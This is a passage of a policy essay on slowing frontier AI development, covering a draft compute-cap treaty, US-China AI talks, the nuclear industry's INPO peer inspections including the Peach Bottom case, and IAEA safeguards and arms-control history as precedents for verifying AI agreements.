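The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is designed to leave as few outsiders as possible. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor training runs that use at least 10^22 computing operations and ban those that use more than 10^24. The treaty is one of the deals that the AI Futures Project has in mind.

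Under these limits, the ban begins at a hundredth of the computing power that brings a model under California's frontier AI law, so no lab could train a successor to today's leading models in the usual way. People could still use current models that were safe.

A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year, a training run of 10^24 operations could match today's run of 10^26 in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This goes further than limiting chips, because governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may work on.

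The coalition could start with the United States and China, which matter most at first because they have the leading labs. Other countries could join later. The controls would also come in stages, with inspections first and tamper-resistant hardware later.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty has serious drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI for as long as the halt lasted, and some companies would have to switch off chips. New ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective. The political will to adopt it did not exist when they published it in 2025, and it still doesn't.

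The treaty would stop both countries, so China couldn't catch up as it could during a domestic slowdown in the US. But it would also preserve the American lead, and Chinese leaders would probably accept a lead of three months more readily than one of two years. Tighter export controls could therefore allow more time to negotiate a treaty but, by widening the lead, make it harder to agree on one.

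### What Washington and Beijing have done

Beijing's first response to the labs was hostile. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) report that the foreign ministry described Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". They attribute this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economic development. Stan reports that the commerce ministry also criticised Amodei's essay. Chinese officials had good reason to dislike the plan, which proposed joint restraint but also asked Washington to cut off their chips.

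Less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments established a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the next round of talks will be in November. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

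Neither statement mentions a limit on AI development. An incident channel could still prevent a disaster, for example if a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese networks and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. It would also give the two governments practice in telling each other about failures, which any later agreement would require. Amodei applauded it in his November essay.

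Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said at his summit with Trump that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. But a government can want AI to stay under human control and still want its companies to develop it as fast as possible.

At least one Chinese lab has promised not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below set thresholds. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, made this promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The promise applies only in extreme cases, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce it. None of the lab leaders who endorsed pacing on 12 September 2026 runs a Chinese company.

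Singer thinks China's position may change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, the short American lead helps in one way, because within months Chinese labs should see for themselves the behaviour that alarmed Amodei and Altman, and would not have to take an American competitor's word for it.

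## Did nuclear power companies succeed in policing one another?

No AI lab has yet had to punish another for breaking an agreement to slow down, so evidence on whether rivals can do so has to come from other industries. American nuclear power is one of the more encouraging cases. Its operators have inspected and graded one another's plants since 1979, and the plants now run far more reliably. But when one company ignored its peers in the 1980s, they made little progress with it for more than two years, until the government shut its plant.

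### One accident, every company's problem

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission investigated and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside strict government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every US utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

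After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear power companies acted mainly out of self-interest, because another accident at one company's plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. This danger gave Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) its title. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and wrote that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident.

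### How the inspections work

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes the system roughly as follows:

1. **Inspection.** About every two years, a team of around 20 people visits each site. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that visit only. They study the plant's data for two weeks and then spend two weeks on site, where they also watch operators handle simulated emergencies.
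2. **Grading.** INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grade from the public.
3. **Comparison.** Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1.
4. **Help.** Other utilities lend experts to weak plants, and INPO checks whether the repairs and reforms have worked.
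5. **Insurance.** Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for plant owners, can see the grades and charges better plants less. It covers damage to the plant, decontamination and interruptions to power production. Owners have to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and none had ever left.

If a company still doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend the company's membership. The company could then lose its insurance, which federal rules require reactor owners to carry.

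Plants also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. The NRC checks whether plants obey federal rules, while INPO holds them to often higher standards. If INPO learns that a plant is breaking the rules, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

In the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, INPO says it has 22 members, about 375 staff (including those on loan) and a budget of about $110 million. It also says that since 2021 it has varied the size of some visits according to a plant's record, and that it monitors performance data between visits.

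INPO thinks that plant employees speak frankly because the results stay private. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an organisation that the industry funds can be impartial.

### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of this system came at the Philadelphia Electric Company's two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a 12-page letter to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board, recounting three years of attempts to get the company to change. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

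INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive and chief operating officer. They returned early, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". At the meeting that followed, management was so defensive that INPO sent a special letter about its attitude. In April 1986 Pate met the two top executives privately. That October the plant's rating improved slightly, to a 4.

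The insurance link doesn't seem to have helped. Philadelphia Electric instructed INPO in November 1984 to send its evaluation reports to the insurer, so the insurer was entitled to see the poor evaluations. Pate's chronology records no action by the insurer before the shutdown.

Milder government pressure failed too. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and the NRC's top staff official wrote to the company's chief executive. In November the NRC's chairman met privately with the chief executive.

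A tip to the NRC finally closed the plant. In late 1986 the company had brought in six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to managers and, when that changed nothing, went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. On 31 March the NRC ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours; the other was already off for refuelling.

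The company then interviewed its staff and contractors, and at least one described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The NRC's notice and Pate's own letter both attribute the shutdown order to reports of sleeping operators, though the oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted it. INPO had correctly diagnosed poor supervision more than two years earlier, but Pate's chronology doesn't mention anyone sleeping until the NRC acted. A scheduled visit is a poor way to find out what a night shift does unobserved. Embedded evaluators at AI labs could have the same problem, which is a good reason to protect employees who report concerns to them.

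INPO had much more influence once the plant was closed. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because the company had not changed its approach to management. INPO inspected the plant again in September and again rated it 5. The chief executive responded by asking, in effect, why INPO was still listing problems when the company had just reorganised.

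The NRC was not satisfied either. Its chairman rebuked the executives in September, and a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard the chairman give.

In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned as president about three weeks later, according to testimony by the watchdog group TMIA (2019).

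The NRC later announced a fine of $1.25 million, its largest ever, and fines of $500 to $1,000 each for 33 operators (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). It allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, roughly 200 times the company's fine (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

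INPO's warnings therefore took effect only when the company could no longer earn money by ignoring them. INPO was still useful, because it kept blaming the executives when the company preferred to blame its operators, and the regulator might have missed the executives' role.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979, though not immediately. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examines unplanned outages, using data on 5,349 periods of continuous operation at 47 plants. Most of these outages begin with a "scram", a rapid shutdown that can put severe stress on equipment.

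| Period | Average time a plant ran before stopping |
|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 26 days |
| 1980–1985 | 33 days |
| 1986–1991 | 53 days |

These averages include stops for planned maintenance. After adjusting for such differences, David and colleagues found that the risk of unplanned outages fell mostly after 1985, and mainly at plants where it had started high. A system that concentrates on the worst performers should produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the good plants had less room to improve.

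Output followed a similar path. The average US reactor produced about 56% of its maximum possible output in 1980, 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. INPO reports that the median plant is now above 93% on a closely related measure, which excludes losses beyond managers' control. But the number of scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years.

It is much harder to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every utility had joined by 1980, so there are no non-members to compare with members. The NRC also introduced reforms in the year after the accident, increased inspections, and in the late 1980s kept several plants shut for years. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, but both organisations had pushed for better training. David and colleagues say the improvement followed efforts led by the NRC, but their method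 can't separate the NRC's influence from INPO's.

The US has not had another meltdown since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. US reactors have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time. With no meltdowns, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one per 1,500 reactor-years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that could still mean a meltdown every 15 years.

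INPO still probably deserves a substantial share of the credit. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has less reason than most to flatter a private inspector, yet he said that today's performance was possible because of INPO (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). He also called its reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### Peer review in Japan before Fukushima

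Japanese companies had peer review too. The Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, which took over an earlier safety network in 2005, periodically reviewed its members' work and analysed reports of operating problems (World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation*). In 2007 an international mission commended the government for updating its safety framework (the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*). Four years later a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The utilities acknowledged "insufficient efforts in the past" and reorganised the institute.

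Japan's nuclear regulator was much weaker than that of the United States. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and APLN's policy brief *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) mentions the accusation that the utilities had "captured" it. In 2000 an inspector who had worked at Fukushima for General Electric told the government that Tokyo Electric, the plant's operator, was concealing damage to a reactor. Officials gave the company his name. In the United States, the regulator had closed the Peach Bottom plant within about a week of a similar tip.

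In Japan, too, an accident at one utility could hurt all the others. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, every reactor in the country was offline. Japanese utilities had as much reason as American ones to police the weakest company, but they didn't do it well enough.

But a tougher regulator might not have made peer review work. Reviews of day-to-day operations can easily miss a seawall that is too low. Tokyo Electric's engineers had estimated in 2008 that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach the site, and the company had not built defences against one by 2011.

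### Would it work for AI labs?

INPO has never asked its members to produce less. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) costs about $10 million, so a utility that follows INPO's advice can expect to sell more electricity. But a lab that keeps to a research compute cap gives up progress it wants. INPO is therefore a better precedent for agreements on security and monitoring than for a limit on speed.

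The utilities also had little to lose by helping one another. In 1979 most of them sold electricity at regulated prices in territories without competitors, so a utility could lend its best engineer to a struggling plant in another state without losing a customer. But if OpenAI sent engineers to inspect Anthropic, they would come back knowing how a competitor trains its models. Labs would therefore need neutral inspectors such as METR, who would lack the same up-to-date experience of running a lab.

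Competition alone need not destroy a system in which companies police one another. Utilities later sold about half of US reactors to companies whose prices were not regulated, and INPO kept all of its members. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems in this line of research and found a much smaller and less certain effect, but no sign that the sales had made reactors more dangerous. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a company that wants to keep a reactor running has a commercial reason to maintain it well, whatever its competitors do.

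INPO's inspectors can also compare each plant with dozens of others built to a few familiar designs. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy the model exactly, because their technology changes faster and they guard more of it from competitors. It added that executives would want assurances about antitrust law. AI labs face all of these difficulties.

An accident at one AI lab also threatens the others less obviously than an accident at one nuclear plant threatens other utilities. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, but Anthropic did not. A disaster that led governments to restrict every lab would change this, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities. But a lab can also break a waiting period without causing an accident, in which case its rivals fall behind but keep their right to operate.

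The largest difference is that a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, while a frontier lab doesn't need one to train a model. The NRC explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it had closed Peach Bottom because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run it safely. It didn't have to prove that an accident was coming. Officials who want to stop a lab from training a model have to find another legal power and justify using it.

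Even nuclear power now has companies outside its system of self-policing. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of the new developers have never built a reactor, and some may see INPO as more bureaucracy. Insurers may persuade them to join once they have plants to insure. The NRC also plans to reduce its own inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture. If Peach Bottom is typical, this could weaken INPO too, because companies take its warnings more seriously when a regulator might act on them.

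### An INPO or a FINRA for AI?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation. They think voluntary bodies can use the labs' expertise without overburdening them, and they make recommendations for the Frontier Model Forum and national regulators.

The 2026 proposals mostly use finance as their model instead. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July, Demis Hassabis called for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds to oversee US brokers. He wanted it running by the end of the year. According to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing. The White House Accord that the labs signed in September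 did not create such a body.

FINRA has powers that INPO lacks. Brokers who deal with the public have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises its rules. An earlier proposal in Lawfare notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The Peach Bottom case suggests that these are the right things to add.

Government supervision might also ease the antitrust problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let brokers fix their commissions together because Congress had given a federal agency the power to review the rates. An AI body might get similar protection only if Congress gave some agency comparable power over it.

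A body that the labs pay for could still treat them leniently. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that safety ratings stay honest when insurers rely on them, and cites the car-rating institute funded by American car insurers. The nuclear industry had an arrangement much like this, but it was not enough at Peach Bottom.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and a body that can limit access to the dangerous ones. A regulator would then enforce safety conditions only on release, so labs could still use unreleased models in their own research.

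## What made nuclear arms agreements verifiable, and when did they fail?

Nuclear arms agreements resemble a pacing agreement more closely than the nuclear utilities' inspections do, because they required governments to give up something they might want. The utilities' inspectors never asked anyone to generate less electricity. Arms inspectors became good at catching violations, but governments still refused inspections or withdrew from agreements, and others often could not agree on a response.

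The central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The system covers most countries, but not equally. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five nuclear-armed members accept checks only at selected facilities.

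### How inspectors track the material

Designing and assembling a simple bomb is easier than getting the uranium or plutonium for it, so the IAEA concentrates on the material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how its checks, known as safeguards, work:

1. **Declaration.** A government lists the facilities that hold nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste sites. It also supplies floor plans, which inspectors compare with the buildings.
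2. **Accounting.** Each facility records how much material it holds, receives and sends away, and the government passes these figures to the IAEA.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories. Some visits follow a schedule and others come at random.
4. **Seals and cameras.** These show whether anyone has opened or moved a container since the last visit. If nobody has, inspectors don't need to measure it again.
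5. **Follow-up.** If the figures don't match, the IAEA asks for an explanation, recounts, or requests a special inspection.

Declarations are useful even when they are false, because a government that lies has to keep many details consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a mineral called barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

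### Why the rules need kilograms and months

Measurements are never exact, so inspectors have to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). It also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should notice that this much is missing.

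| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | Same amounts | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20%.

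According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors assume the worst case, in which a government already has secret workshops, has practised with dummy parts and has built the rest of the bomb. They therefore aim to detect stolen material within about the time it would take to turn it into the missing component.

The significant quantity affects how many items inspectors must check. In an invented example, a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, so a government that wants 8 kg has to empty at least four. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those four, inspectors must check 87 cans at random. If the government instead takes half a kilogram from each of 16 cans, inspectors need to check only 26, but with more precise instruments. If the significant quantity were 2 kg, the government could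 take it all from one can, and inspectors would have to check 180.

Baker notes that critics consider the official quantities too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight, and the timetable too slow for modern enrichment plants. But even with a debatable number, inspectors know how much work to do and governments know what they will have to explain.

A pacing agreement would need similar numbers. Suppose its members want to catch a secret training run of 10^26 operations before it finishes. A hidden cluster that does 10^19 operations per second (roughly 10,000 to 20,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed, depending on the precision of the arithmetic) would need about 116 days, so auditors would have to look for such clusters at least every three months. If better algorithms cut the operations needed to train the same model by two-thirds within a year, the cluster would need only 39 days.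 The members would therefore have to keep revising their numbers, whereas the IAEA has used much the same numbers for decades.

### Iraq hid its programme from inspectors

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, a complex the IAEA had been visiting. The earlier inspectors had missed it because their job was to check declared material, and they had little authority to look elsewhere.

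Governments responded by writing the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997. Members that adopt it must also report related activities, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Adoption is voluntary, but 136 states had a protocol in force, according to an undated IAEA brochure.

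Baker concludes that inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, and that the IAEA's own analysis can't replace those tips. He finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applied. This is encouraging, although his record would not include a secret programme that nobody found.

If auditors checked only the data centres that labs declared, they would repeat the mistake inspectors made in Iraq. Labs have no spy satellites, so they would need chip sales records, whistleblowers or help from a government to find undeclared ones.

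### North Korea was caught and left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested several batches, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the treaty.

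The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the country agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

That deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council that February, but the Council imposed its first major sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

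Inspectors therefore needed only a few samples to do their job, and they did it fourteen years before the test. But a member under suspicion could leave the agreement instead of answering inspectors' questions. An agreement between AI labs to slow down could make leaving harder by requiring a long notice period and keeping a lab's escrow deposit until auditors finish any open investigation.

### Iran kept a deal that the United States left

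In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and its stockpile to 300 kg in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors could monitor continuously and had wider access under an Additional Protocol, and they repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected to its terms, including the dates on which some limits would expire. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them openly. IAEA (2020) records that inspectors were still checking Iran's commitments during 2019, so they could measure how far Iran exceeded the limits but could not stop it. In 2021 Iran ended the extra access the deal had given inspectors and began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

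By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of this uranium. The IAEA still used that figure in September 2026 because it had nothing newer (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). The stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

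Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. A second war, which began in February 2026 and ended with a memorandum in June, did not destroy the nuclear programme either. In the three months before its November meeting, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA had seen regular traffic at the tunnels where Iran is thought to store its enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On 12 November, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal.

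Iran argues that information from inspections could reach Washington and help it plan more attacks. It cites an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)). The fear is plausible after two wars, though it is also a convenient excuse for a government with something to hide. Labs have a similar but milder worry about embedded evaluators.

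### Who acts on the inspectors' reports?

The IAEA can report a country when it cannot verify what has happened to the nuclear material there, even without proof that the government is building a bomb. This is a good rule for a pacing agreement to copy, because otherwise a lab could escape blame by refusing a check.

Governments decide what happens next. The NPT specifies no penalties. The IAEA can cut off technical help and suspend a country's membership rights, but this is unlikely to stop a government determined to have the bomb. Stronger measures usually need a Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto.

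The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 and again in September 2026, both times after a clear finding by inspectors. The first time, the major powers agreed on a response, and the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. In 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with Russia and China against. Both can veto Council action, so the Council is unlikely to act (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).

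Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a participant complained that Iran was breaking the terms, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This let a permanent member veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them and Iran did not readmit the inspectors. An AI agreement could similarly release escrow money automatically, but even an automatic penalty works best while the offender still has something to gain by returning to the agreement.

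### The testing pause of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats tried to negotiate a ban. Each government announced its own pause, with no treaty and no inspectors.

The pause held for almost three years, apart from two Soviet tests in its first days. But little obliged the countries to continue it. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. The United States resumed testing within two weeks.

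Soviet engineers must have been preparing tests for months, which no agreement forbade. In October 1961 they exploded the largest bomb in history. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958. AI labs that paused only their training runs would build up a similar backlog, which Lifland calls a "software overhang".

A more durable agreement followed in 1963, when the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. Telling an underground test from an earthquake was harder, and they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States wanted seven a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. So they left underground tests out of the ban and continued them for decades. A cap on training compute would leave a similar gap, because labs could still make progress in other ways.

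### New START and the end of limits

The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own arsenals. Their agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods for verification, because Soviet leaders thought inspectors would spy. From 1987 the two sides accepted inspections too, first for intermediate-range missiles and later for long-range ones. At a few missile factories, about 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked whatever came out of the gates.

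New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these treaties. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The two countries had used the only extension the treaty allowed in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

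Russia had offered to keep New START's limits, but the American government wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic moves for six months. In September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

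China has little reason to accept a cap on nuclear warheads. It has more than 600, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). On 19 November the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). China could also object to a freeze on AI if it would be left behind.

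### Are AI chips like uranium?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to this history for lessons about AI, and concluded that the comparison can inform policy despite the differences between nuclear technology and AI. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that the two technologies are too different for an AI version of the IAEA.

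Supporters of verifiable AI agreements start from the physical inputs. Nobody can build a bomb without uranium or plutonium, or an advanced AI model without specialised chips (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Chips have some advantages for inspectors, who can use a unique identifier on each one to check that it is where its owner says. Few companies make the best chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

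Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, checking compute-intensive AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, far less than labs spend on computing. But Baker assumes that engineers will develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and he leaves aside whether governments would agree to the rules.

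AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the best-developed case against comparing AI agreements with nuclear ones. It argues that AI has no real equivalent of plutonium, because smugglers evade chip controls, Chinese companies may learn to make comparable chips, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Technical knowledge and trained models can also be copied without limit.

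This is a strong argument against trying to stop AI from spreading, as the NPT tries to do with nuclear weapons. It matters less for a pacing agreement among companies that already have the technology. Auditors would need to know what a few very large clusters were doing, and a smuggled shipment of chips would matter only if it was big enough to train or improve a frontier model. The treaties that limited American and Soviet arsenals are therefore a better precedent for pacing than the NPT.

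A missed breach is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons because models can be copied. A government that steals 8 kg of plutonium can build about one bomb, and needs another 8 kg for the next. A lab that secretly trains a better model can run as many copies as its chips allow and use them to develop the model's successor. An AI agreement might therefore need a better chance of catching a breach than the IAEA's 90 to 95% for its most sensitive material.

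Weighing a can of plutonium can reveal that some has been taken, but counting chips would not reveal that a lab had used them for forbidden research, because the chips would still be in their racks. Auditors would therefore need records of computing use as well as a chip count.

Agreements can be verified even when companies rather than governments hold the technology. Private firms run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and their governments require them to keep accounts of their nuclear material and admit inspectors. If AI labs made an agreement without a government, no one would require them to do the equivalent.

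The hardest difference to overcome may be that AI labs, by stopping, would give up some of the most valuable work their chips can do. *Draconian measures can increase the risk* argues that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, whereas AI chips have a great many. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. Countries could give up the bomb and keep their reactors, but the computing power that serves a lab's customers can also train its next model.

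Supporters of the comparison reply that the line between peaceful and military nuclear work was never obvious either. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay, and that governments adopted the checks they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Labs could likewise agree on what counts as "capabilities research" and how to check for it, although they would have to revise the definition more often.

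Baker recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. But labs might not accept wider checks until someone uncovers a hidden violation like Iraq's. They could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start what kinds of evidence would let auditors inspect sites outside the declared data centres.

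## Have research pauses and industry screening worked in biotechnology?

In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some of their own experiments without a treaty, inspectors or fines, and as far as anyone knows they all complied. This is only limited evidence that a pacing agreement among AI labs would hold, because few of those biologists had anything to sell. Companies that sell DNA have shared the cost of a safety check for years, although some of their competitors skip it. Only drug approval, which is compulsory, has reliably made commercial rivals wait.

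### The moratorium of 1974

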